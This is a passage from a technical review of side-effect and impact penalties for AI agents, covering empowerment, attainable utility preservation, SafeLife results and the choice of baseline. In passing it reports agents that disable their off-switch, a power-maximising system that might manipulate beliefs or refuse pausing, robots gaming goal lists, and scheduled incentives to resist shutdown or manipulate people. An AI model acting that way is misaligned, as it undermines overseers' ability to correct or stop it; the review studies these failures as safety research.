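Even with only one person to consider, more bits of control may not help that person achieve anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which a robot decides which of two interfaces works for the next three steps. One is a board with seven switches that do nothing useful, and the other lets the person reach any one of four goals.

At each step, the person can flip one of the seven switches or do nothing. Over three steps, that makes 8³, or 512, possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the useful interface, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories and 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore activates the useless board. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues counted whole histories, but counting only end states would lead to the same choice, with 6 bits for the board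 and 2.3 for the useful interface.

Mutual information can't detect a scrambled interface either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite an observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that randomly reassigning the keys doesn't change the mutual information between commands and results. Each key still has a definite effect, even though it's no longer the effect the person expects.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should manage human power by a measure based on goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set out the version that Heitzig and Potham published in 2026. For each goal g on a list, C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they tried. A person's power is

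log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more. If ζ is 2, a goal that the person is certain to attain contributes 1 to the sum, while two goals with a 50% chance each contribute only 0.5 together. In the example with the two interfaces, the useful one gives the person a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With the useless board, the sum is 0 and the power is minus infinity.

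C(g) is very close to reachability, since both are the expected value of a discount factor raised to the number of steps needed. They differ in that a goal can include many states, and C(g) uses a model of how the person really behaves, while reachability assumes the best possible policy. Protecting people's control this way therefore still requires estimating how well somebody can reach each of a list of goals, with the added difficulty of modelling that person.

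Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches. Even so, the reported rank correlation implies that empowerment ranks two states in the same order as Heitzig and Potham's measure only about four times in five.

The swapped-state objection also applies to the newer measure. If a person can certainly attain eight goals, and a robot makes one of them impossible while enabling a previously unattainable one on the list, the person's power is 3 bits before and after, because the formula is designed to treat all goals alike. To detect the loss, a penalty would have to compare each C(g) with its value in the baseline state before summing, as relative reachability does for states.

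Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a gridworld and believe it might be safer than maximising an ordinary reward. But they warn that, among other troubling possibilities, a system might manipulate what people believe or sometimes refuse to be paused. They expect such behaviour only where it increases people's total power, and they leave open whether it would then be undesirable. The result also depends on which goals are listed, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this power could game the choice of goals.

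## Can a few random goals replace the states?

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power requires someone to draw up a list of goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generated their goals at random instead. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals unrelated to its task. They hoped that an agent that stayed able to pursue arbitrary goals would usually stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

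### The penalty

Each random goal is an *auxiliary reward function*, which assigns rewards but serves only to measure the agent's options. Its *attainable utility* is the highest total discounted reward that the agent could still obtain from it. The penalty compares *action values*. Q_i(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect from auxiliary function i if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible for that function. If ∅ stands for the no-op, the penalty for an action is

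(1/m) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the m auxiliary functions. Suppose there are three, and the agent could obtain 10, 8 and 6 after doing nothing but 7, 8 and 6.5 after breaking a vase. The changes are 3, 0 and 0.5, so the penalty is about 1.17. As before, the designer multiplies it by a weight β and subtracts it from the reward. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by what the agent could obtain after doing nothing, so that the size of the random rewards doesn't matter.

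Relative reachability has nearly the same form. Reachability is itself a value function, so relative reachability amounts to one auxiliary function for every state. That means about a billion functions for a room with 30 vases, whereas Turner and colleagues normally used 30 functions.

The two penalties also have different baselines. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, whereas relative reachability usually compares against never having acted. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains as well as losses, even when the agent becomes better at something useful. Turner and colleagues' reason is that people must be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it hides. By hiding, it can still pursue all the auxiliary goals, so its attainable utilities are higher than if it had done nothing, and a penalty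 on losses alone would not count that gain.

### Tests in five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in the Box world and four other gridworlds. In the other four, the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth, disable its own off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to a person. Each auxiliary function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the action values in a table over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000.

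They also tested variants that each changed one design choice. "Yes" in the table means the best possible outcome.

| Penalty | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, with a model of the world | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
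| With a model, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| With a model, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| With a model, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The version that passed every test used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead. Without the model, the agent disabled the off-switch. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so the action values for waiting and for disabling the switch immediately hardly differ. Turner and colleagues calculated the penalty for an auxiliary function that rewards staying switched on. Disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give 250.

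These results are weak evidence about whether random goals are better than states. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it penalised gains and made its comparison step by step. They also noted that Krakovna and colleagues had found that it passed the vase test without discounting. They claimed that the advantage of random goals is that an agent has to learn only a few value functions.

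The weight β needs care because finishing a task can itself incur a large penalty. When the agent reached its goal, the episode ended and all its attainable utilities fell to 0. After scaling, the penalty for this was exactly β and the reward for reaching the goal was 1, so the agent never finished when β was above 1.

### SafeLife and its side-effect score

The Box world has only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the method to SafeLife, which builds on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. Some patterns stay still, some flicker for ever, and others grow chaotically.

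In SafeLife, an agent walks around such a grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. Its task is either to build patterns in marked areas or to remove red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which break easily and don't affect the agent's reward. The eight cells around the agent are frozen, so it can disturb a changing pattern just by walking past. Some levels contain *spawners*, which create new cells at random.

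The benchmark levels in *SafeLife 1.0* have 26 by 26 cells. Even if each cell could only be alive or dead, that would allow about 10²⁰³ arrangements, far more than the billions of states that Turner and colleagues give. With spawners present, almost every state the agent visits is new.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. It is an *earth mover's distance*, the least total effort needed to turn one arrangement into the other by moving cells. *SafeLife 1.0* sets this effort at about 0.2 for moving a cell one place, 0.76 for moving it five places, and 1 for creating or destroying a cell. Turner and colleagues give a rule of thumb that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score. The agent never sees this score, and the penalty treats green cells the same as any others.

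### Training with a single goal

Turner and colleagues couldn't give every state its own random reward, because learning the action values would have taken far too much experience. Their main method used a single auxiliary function and had four stages.

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and the program stores what it sees.
2. A neural network called a *variational autoencoder* trains on these pictures. Its encoder reduces each picture to one number, and its decoder tries to rebuild the picture from that number. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward.
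3. The agent trains on the auxiliary reward for one million steps while a second network learns the action values.
4. The agent trains on its real task, with the penalty, for 3.9 million steps. The value network no longer changes, and β rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If β is too large early on, the agent learns to do nothing before it has learned the task.

The program calculates the penalty from only two outputs of the value network, one for the chosen action and one for the no-op. It doesn't need a list of states, a distance between images or a simulation of what would have happened without the agent. A full run took about eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six for an agent without the penalty. But the method assumes that the environment has a no-op, as SafeLife does.

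Nobody chose what the encoder's number should stand for, but it has to summarise the picture well enough for the decoder to rebuild it, so it isn't random in the way the gridworld rewards were. Turner and colleagues also tried a version without the autoencoder, in which they gave random weights to the parts of a coarser picture.

### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared the method with an unpenalised agent trained by *proximal policy optimisation*, a widely used learning algorithm. They also tested a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. The agent builds patterns in "append" tasks and removes red cells in "prune" tasks. Only append-spawn contains spawners, and append-still has more green cells than append-still-easy.

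| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Simple state-change penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | higher | 27.8% | similar side effects, lower reward |
| prune-still-easy | about equal | about 75% | fewer side effects, lower reward |
| append-still | lower | 63% | fewer side effects, lower reward |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |

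The method reduced side effects on all four tasks, with no loss of reward on three of them. Its success on append-spawn matters most, because counting changed cells works well only where nothing changes by itself. With spawners, this simple penalty punishes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In *SafeLife 1.0*, agents with a similar penalty tended to interfere by destroying the spawners to stop them from producing new patterns.

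Turner and colleagues objected that, on the two static tasks where the simple penalty caused less damage, it also restricted harmless changes. The penalty applies when an agent moves a crate, even if the agent can easily move it back, and agents with this penalty consistently earned less reward. Still, a designer who cared only about preserving a static room would have done better with the simple penalty on those tasks.

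The 27.8% figure looks less certain given the same paper's second experiment, which varied the settings on append-still-easy. With the default settings, the penalised agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned 98% as much reward. The two experiments used different randomly generated levels, and the paper's data suggest that results depend on which levels the agent gets. A reduction of between a half and three quarters is a fairer summary for this task than the 27.8% figure alone.

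The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published its reviews of the submitted draft of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They are mostly favourable but raise similar doubts. One reviewer saw the work as a proof of concept rather than a thorough comparison of methods. Another noted large overlaps between the learning curves and asked what a given percentage of side effects would mean in a more realistic environment.

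### Familiar levels and additional goals

In the main experiment, Turner and colleagues trained each agent on a set of eight levels and tested it on the same eight, so the results don't show whether an agent would avoid side effects on new levels. The second experiment gives some evidence, because in one condition every episode took place on a new level. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but even agents trained with the worst version of the penalty caused fewer than the unpenalised agent.

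Agents that used the single-number encoder earned less reward as the number of levels grew, possibly because one number is too little to describe many different levels. When every level was new, an encoder that produced 16 numbers showed potential to reduce side effects substantially without lowering the reward.

For most level counts, however, encoders that output more numbers led to more side effects. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the networks had learned these auxiliary values poorly. The experiment therefore can't show whether richer goals are worse in themselves or only harder to learn.

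In the gridworlds, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects, but in SafeLife, four or eight did worse than one. The SafeLife result may not be evidence against averaging over many goals, because of how the study generated them. With an encoder that produces a single number, every auxiliary reward is that number or a multiple of it. The four or eight goals would then have been copies of one goal, each with its own imperfectly trained value network. If so, nobody has yet tested in SafeLife whether several *different* one-number goals do better than one.

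The weight β worked over a narrower range than it did for relative reachability in the Box world. In SafeLife, raising the final β from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A designer who can't observe the side effects would have to choose β without knowing how much damage each value prevents.

### Why would one goal be enough?

Turner and colleagues suspect that the attainable utilities of different reward functions rise and fall together. For example, someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, even though the two activities are unrelated. In SafeLife, destroying a pattern might likewise lower the attainable utility of most reward functions, and so probably that of any single one. They saw support for this in the gridworlds, where five random functions were enough to protect the box. They argued that one would expect to need an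 enormous number if the values were unrelated.

Five goals can be enough even if they are unrelated. Suppose that each goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state in the room of vases, and that the robot is so patient that travel time hardly matters. The reward it can obtain then depends on the best state it can still reach. Any particular vase is intact in that state half of the time. Breaking the vase therefore has a 1 in 2 chance of reducing the obtainable reward for each goal, independently of the other goals. The chance that it reduces the reward for none of the five is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2 for a single goal.

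Such goals have a worse problem in large rooms. If the robot can reach N states, the best of N random rewards is N/(N + 1) on average. In a room with three vases, breaking them one by one lowers this from 0.89 to 0.80, then to 0.67 and 0.50. Each loss is larger than the last, whereas in relative reachability the losses shrink. In a room with thirty vases, the first breakage lowers the best reward by only about a billionth, because half a billion states remain and one of them is almost certain to be nearly as good. But none of those states is a substitute for a person who wants the broken vase intact. Independent random rewards would therefore fail to protect the first vases even if the agent learned their values perfectly.

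A goal that rewards features of the world avoids this weakness. Suppose an auxiliary function gives each vase a random weight between −1 and 1 and adds up the weights of the intact ones. The penalty for breaking a vase with a positive weight is then the same whether it is the first vase broken or the thirtieth. A single such goal protects only about half of the vases, because the other half have negative weights.

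The SafeLife encoder may have produced something similar, since the number it outputs has to reflect what is in the picture. That would fit the results, in which 28% to 75% of the side effects remained. The version with random weights for parts of the picture almost halved side effects on append-spawn but made no difference on prune-still-easy, so the choice of goal matters. Turner and colleagues didn't establish what their auxiliary values responded to, but hoped that interpreting the value networks would explain the results.

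Turner and colleagues also considered that the penalty might help the agent learn its task. On append-still-easy, the penalised agent learned faster than the unpenalised one once it had started on the real task. Using a bonus or penalty to speed up learning is called *shaping*, and it normally requires some knowledge of the task. *SafeLife 1.0* had found a trade-off between safety and performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this trade-off may be unavoidable for perfect agents but not for agents still imperfect after training.

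Shaping might also reduce side effects indirectly, because an agent that finishes sooner has less time to do damage, but shorter episodes can't explain the whole reduction. On append-spawn, the penalised agent's episodes were 67% as long as the unpenalised agent's. If damage grew in proportion to time, this alone would have reduced side effects to 67% of the unpenalised agent's level, but they fell to 39%. On append-still, the penalised agent caused fewer side effects even though its episodes were longer (about 780 steps compared with 472).

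In a later note on the web page for *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an agent's goals. He now regards rewards as signals that shape a network during training. On that view, the penalty matters because of how it changes learning, and an argument about what a perfect agent would do may not explain that effect.

### How reversibility limits the penalty

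Turner and colleagues also proved that an action can't change attainable utility by much if the agent can easily undo it. Let V(s) be the attainable utility of some reward function in state s, with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can certainly get from s to s′ in k₁ steps and back again in k₂. Then

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

An agent in s can always go to s′ first. At worst, it earns nothing for k₁ steps and then obtains V(s′), so V(s) is at least γ^k₁ · V(s′). The same argument applies from s′ to s. The bound follows because no attainable utility can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

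In the SafeLife experiments, γ was 0.97, so attainable utility could be at most about 33. If the agent needs five steps to push a crate and five to return everything to its place, attainable utility changes by at most 4.7, or 14% of the maximum. If it needs fifty steps each way, the limit rises to 26, or 78%. This limit applies to every reward function on this scale, including the one the designers should have specified, so an agent that can quickly get back to the starting state can't have done much harm as measured by that function.

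The proof by Turner and colleagues limits the penalty for changes that the agent can undo but sets no minimum for those it can't, so it supports only half of their conclusion that the penalty is proportional to irreversibility. For example, a robot can permanently break a vase without any penalty if its only auxiliary goal doesn't involve that vase.

The bound also requires the agent to return with certainty to exactly the same state. That is reasonable for crates in a static level, but it almost never holds when spawners keep creating cells at random. The bound therefore almost never applies to append-spawn, the task that provides the best evidence for the method. It also covers only true attainable utilities, while the agent's penalty is computed from a network's estimates.

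### Work since 2020

Partnership on AI, the non-profit that created SafeLife, runs a public benchmark for it, and its *SafeLife* page explains how researchers can submit their own agents. It is unclear, though, whether anyone has independently repeated the single-goal experiment. Turner and colleagues listed harder pruning and navigation tasks in SafeLife as future work.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops the theory by describing side-effect avoidance as a game in which a person knows the objective from the start but tells the AI system only later. Until then, the system should act so that it can do well on average over all the objectives it considers plausible. This formulation resembles the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues and gives a reason for preserving attainable utility. It also suggests that the auxiliary goals should resemble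 objectives people might have, which a random generator can't guarantee.

*Be Considerate* (2021) contrasts attainable utility preservation, which depends on the agent's own abilities, with rewards that also depend on how well another agent can do. The distinction matters for the robot that locks a person in a room, because the robot's own attainable utilities hardly change. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) calls for a corresponding theory for groups of AI agents, which would protect a supervisor's ability to intervene.

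*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models by replacing the auxiliary action values with scores from a panel of weaker models. Each weaker model scores the main agent's proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores. The method raises β after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one, to keep the long-run rate of harm near a target the user chooses.

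In tests with a coding agent that was sometimes instructed to insert security flaws, the system kept the rate of flawed code close to its targets, although it solved fewer problems than an unconstrained agent. This shows that the form of the penalty can be useful well beyond gridworlds, but it doesn't show that random goals can be, because the overseers are language models told to look for anything suspicious. The penalty still counts changes in both directions, so an overseer that rates an action safer than the cautious alternative adds as much to the penalty as one that rates it more dangerous by the same amount.

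## From which moment should "doing nothing" be counted?

In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, changing only the baseline was enough to make an agent block a pallet or put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt. What changes from one baseline to another is the moment at which the imaginary idleness begins. Assume for now that the agent has a harmless no-op. At step t, a designer can compare the actual state with any of these:

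- the *starting state*, in which the agent found the world
- the *idle-since-start* state, which would exist if the agent had chosen the no-op at all t steps
- the *last-step* state, which would exist if the agent had acted as it did until step t − 1 and then chosen the no-op once

Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a clock and smashes a vase at 12:10. In the starting state, the vase is whole and the clock shows noon. At 12:15, the vase is whole in the idle-since-start state and smashed in the last-step state, and the clock shows 12:15 in both.

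Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about what people have already arranged to their liking. The starting-state baseline assumes they have arranged the state in which the agent finds the world. The idle-since-start baseline assumes they have arranged the processes already running in that world, such as the clock. The last-step baseline assumes they keep adjusting those processes in response to what the agent does.

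### Taking a diner's food

The Sushi world, in which a belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it, shows what the starting-state baseline rewards. In the 2019 version, the agent earned 50 for reaching a goal square, and the route past the dish was no longer than the route that removed the dish from the belt. An agent without a penalty had no reason to prefer either route, and left the dish alone most of the time.

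Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability with the starting-state baseline made the agent take the dish. Suppose the dish is uneaten in half of all states. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can't reach any of those states, so the penalty without discounting is 1/2 at every later step. Taking the dish off the belt avoids most of that penalty. With either of the other baselines, the person eats the dish in the comparison world too, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it there.

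The unreachability penalty passed this test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because it couldn't affect the agent's choices. The agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition. An agent should depart from its baseline policy only for the sake of its task, so they set the task reward to 0 and ask whether any reason to depart remains. Let r_aux be the extra reward meant to prevent side effects, and let

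W_π(s₀) = E[Σ γ^t · r_aux(t)]

be the total that policy π can expect from it, starting in state s₀. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy has a higher W(s₀) than the baseline policy.

They illustrate this with a world of two states, "dish whole" and "dish eaten". If the agent does nothing, the person eats the dish at the first step, but the dish stays whole if the agent holds on to it. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, with each state equally likely as a future goal. The simple future-task reward, which has no baseline, gives a total of about 0.55 for doing nothing and 0.95 for holding the dish forever, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

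With the reference agent that does nothing, the total for doing nothing is still 0.55, but the total for holding the dish falls to 0.50. The reference agent can never make the dish whole again, so that goal no longer adds any reward. The agent that holds the dish is also one step behind on the other goal.

The general proof for deterministic worlds is that the reward for a goal can't exceed γ^n′, where n′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs, and an agent that follows the baseline policy always earns exactly this maximum. Results from the 2020 version of the Sushi gridworld, where taking the dish required a detour, are consistent with the proof. Without a baseline, agents trained on exact values made the detour in every episode, and agents trained on learned values made it 0.64 times per episode on average. With the baseline, they rarely or never did.

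The proof does not extend to random events. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not intervene when the person is going to knock over the vase, and should leave the vase intact otherwise. A comparison with the average outcome can't require both.

Under the definition, relative reachability has no interference incentive in a deterministic world with either the idle-since-start or the last-step baseline, because the penalty can't be negative and an agent that does nothing always incurs 0. But the definition covers only an agent without a task. Other incentives can appear once a task has led the agent away from its baseline.

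### Putting the vase back

In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it alone.

With the idle-since-start baseline and discounting, relative reachability made the agent take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it broke. Undoing an effect to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, and the agent offset its effect even with the best one.

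The penalty arises because the vase is broken in the comparison world. Suppose the agent would need five steps to break the vase after rescuing it. With γ_r at 0.99, saving the vase lowers the reachability of every broken-vase state by up to 5%. If half of all states have a broken vase, the penalty is at most about 0.025 per step. That is tiny next to the reward of 50, but the agent has already collected that reward and would keep it after breaking the vase, which would remove the penalty.

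With the last-step baseline, the agent is penalized only once for taking the vase off. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase where it is, so the saved vase is already part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The results for relative reachability with the usual "max" were as follows.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase, with discounting | Vase, without discounting |
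|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish | vase stays safe | vase stays safe |
| Idle since start | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | vase stays safe |
| Last step | leaves the dish | vase stays safe | vase stays safe |

Without discounting, as in the last column, saving the vase incurs no penalty under the idle-since-start baseline because the agent could still break it, so there is nothing to offset. However, an undiscounted penalty also leaves out every other effect that the agent could reverse, however slowly.

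The idle-since-start baseline also does not by itself protect the off-switch. In a further test, penalties on losses alone led the agent to disable it. Penalties on changes in both directions did not, but they all made the agent put the vase back, because a saved vase makes new states reachable. With this baseline, no version of relative reachability or attainable utility reliably passed both tests.

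### Damage that comes later

The last-step baseline includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the penalty can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is whole and the agent could still lift it off, so every state is as reachable as before if reachability is not discounted. When the vase breaks, doing nothing for that last step would not have saved it, so the vase is also broken in the baseline and the penalty is 0 at every step.

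A vase dropped from a tall building is a common illustration of this problem, but it suits relative reachability less well. If nobody can catch the vase, the states in which it is whole on its shelf become unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, so the penalty applies immediately. The baseline misses delayed damage mainly when the agent could still prevent it.

*Inaction rollouts* are the usual repair. A program simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. In the 2019 formula, Krakovna and colleagues replace the reachability of each state x with a weighted average over the idle future:

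RV(s; x) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^k · R(s_k; x)

where s_k is the state after k idle steps from s, and the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With γ at 0.9, a state with a whole vase remains reachable for the first two terms after the agent puts the vase on the belt, which add up to 0.19. From the baseline state the total is 1, so the loss is 0.81. If half of all states have a whole vase, the penalty is about 0.41, close to the 0.5 for smashing the vase outright.

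Turner and colleagues instead compared the two futures at a single moment, nine steps into their short episodes. This is simpler but misses any damage that happens later.

In a small deterministic world, the weighted average is cheap because it satisfies

RV(s; x) = (1 − γ) · R(s; x) + γ · RV(I(s); x)

where I(s) is the state that follows s after one no-op. The program can calculate each value once and look it up afterwards. In a large world where states hardly ever recur, it has to simulate the future afresh. With γ at 0.99, covering 99% of the weight takes about 460 idle steps. With 100 representative states, that means about 46,000 new reachabilities at every real step, even if the program reuses the previous step's simulation for the baseline. Without rollouts, it needs 200. If events are random, the program also has to simulate many futures and average them.

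A network could in principle learn RV from the same equation, but its errors would add to those in the learned reachabilities. The published tests of rollouts all used a perfect model of the world. The SafeLife experiments, the only ones discussed here in a large environment, used the last-step baseline without rollouts.

Predicting a single idle step is much easier. In their 2020 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues estimated the effect of the no-op from what the agent had seen, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried the no-op. Their results were similar to those with an exact model, even though they used these predictions to count "doing nothing" from the start of the episode.

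Counting from the start of the episode needs no rollouts for this kind of damage, since the penalty rises when the vase breaks and stays high. But the program must keep simulating a world the agent never sees, so errors in the simulation build up over the episode and observations can't correct them. The last-step baseline instead starts again from the observed state at every step.

Chaotic environments make long comparisons harder. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if small movements eventually change the weather, almost any action makes the actual world differ from the one in which the agent does nothing. A large penalty weight β then stops the agent from acting, while a small one fails to prevent real damage. They expect the problem to get worse as agents become better at predicting the details.

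Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its next action. A robot that jumps would be penalized for crashing, even if it would actually have prepared to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead, which would require a model of every action, not just the no-op.

Other agents complicate the choice of baseline. If the agent builds a machine that keeps working by itself, the simulated "idle" future includes everything the machine does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that the last-step baseline then becomes an idle baseline that starts when the agent builds the machine, so the known problems of idle baselines return.

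The last-step baseline soon includes whatever people do in response to the agent, so the agent isn't penalized for their free choices. But a comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* warns that this gives the agent a reason to manipulate people into causing effects it would otherwise be penalized for.

### The open door

Even with perfect rollouts, a problem remains, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with an example. An agent has to go to the store. To leave the house it must open the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door behind it, which takes one more step.

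1. When the agent opens the door, the simulation from the actual state shows the wind breaking the vase. The simulation from the baseline state, in which the door is still shut, shows the vase whole. The agent incurs a penalty.
2. The agent is now outside, next to the open door. Doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase would break, so the broken vase has become the default.
3. If the agent walks on to the store, the vase breaks just as it would have by default, so there is no further penalty. If the agent closes the door first, it saves the vase but doesn't get the earlier penalty back.

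The agent incurs the same penalty for opening the door whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it saves a step by leaving it open. If the penalty covers changes in both directions, as in attainable utility preservation, closing the door adds to the penalty because an unbroken vase differs from the default. If β is large enough, the agent never goes to the store, although it could have made the trip without doing harm.

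The idle-since-start baseline compares the actual world with one where the agent is still at home and the vase is whole. If the vase breaks, the agent is therefore penalized from that moment until the episode ends, and it can avoid the penalty by closing the door. Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes the agent's earlier action, but here the designer wants the agent to offset.

### Which effects should the agent undo?

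Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the purpose of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it afterwards. Keeping the vase on the conveyor belt from breaking is the purpose of the task, so the agent should leave the vase intact. The last-step baseline discourages offsetting in both cases, while the idle-since-start baseline encourages it in both.

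In 2020 they recommended counting from the start and using the task reward to protect the result. The agent would receive a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. The penalty is at most 0.025 · β per step, so the reward for keeping the vase whole would outweigh it for any β below 40. They argue that this is a fair demand on the designer, who can't list everything the agent should not do but has to say what the task is meant to achieve.

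Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, the finished state may have side effects of its own, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those side effects. If taking the vase off jams the belt, for example, the reward for the unbroken vase could outweigh the penalty for the jam. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns rewards bit by bit as it works. Third, an agent that keeps earning rewards after its task is done has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

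The shutdown objection is the most serious for relative reachability. In its usual form with the idle-since-start baseline, the agent already disabled its off-switch to reach a goal. If the reward continued after the goal, the agent would have that motive for as long as it runs. A designer could penalise gains in reachability as well as losses, but this would also penalise improvements that people want.

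Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline separates good offsetting from bad, and outline one that might. Their proposed baseline uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly causes. The agent must not undo anything that the finished task causes, but it may undo everything else. The vase is whole because the agent took it off the belt, so it has to stay whole. The open door comes before the arrival at the store and is not a result of it, so the agent may close it.

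Someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks without a goal state. The rule would also stop the agent from undoing harmful results of finishing the task. The jammed belt is a consequence of the rescue, just as the unbroken vase is, so the agent could not clear the jam.

The dispute rests on worked examples. The 2020 experiments did not include the door example or test whether rewarding the finished state prevents offsetting, although both could be tested in a gridworld.

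### Later proposals

A simpler compromise is to restart the idle count whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the comparison world begins with the vase already off the belt, so the agent has no reason to put it back. It earns nothing between opening the door and reaching the store, so it still has a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. Damage that has not yet appeared when the count restarts would also go unpenalized unless the program simulates the future at that point.

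Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a limited time window. The agent plans its next few steps together, and the program compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had been idle since the window began. This gives the agent a reason to undo recent effects, such as an open door, but not old ones. Naiff and Goel argue that people may have made plans that depend on an old change, so reversing it could do serious harm.

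But how old an effect is doesn't show whether it is part of the task. An agent can put a rescued vase back on its belt within a few steps, well inside any window long enough to be useful for the door. Naiff and Goel accept some harmful offsetting of this kind, which they think may not be too bad in the short term. The agent would also avoid the penalty for damage that appears after the window closes.

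*All’s Well That Ends Well* changes how the penalties add up. If d_t is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at step t, the penalty for the next action is

γ · d_{t+1} − d_t

If the two states are the same at the start, the discounted sum of these penalties over T steps is γ^T · d_T, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total therefore depends only on how different the two states are at the end. Suppose opening a door raises the distance from 0 to 1, closing it returns the distance to 0, and γ is 0.9. Opening the door adds a penalty of 0.9. Closing it adds −1, or −0.9 after discounting, which cancels the penalty for opening it.

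Unlike the last-step baseline, this gives the agent a reason to close the door. With an idle-since-start baseline, though, the agent also recovers its penalty by returning the vase to the belt before the episode ends. The formula removes the penalty for any temporary effect, whether or not that effect ought to be temporary.

Choosing a different moment can't fix another fault, *time-inconsistency*, in which an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In attainable utility preservation, an agent can lower its penalty by making itself temporarily unable to pursue the auxiliary goals, even if it never meant to pursue them. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) traces this fault to calculating what the agent could achieve with its best possible policy, not to the baseline that restarts at every step. Relative reachability also assumes the best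 possible policy, so it should have the same weakness.

The last-step baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize doing nothing, the same reasons Turner and colleagues gave in 2019. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes comparison with an agent that takes no action as typical of research on side effects.

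## When is "doing nothing" unavailable or meaningless?

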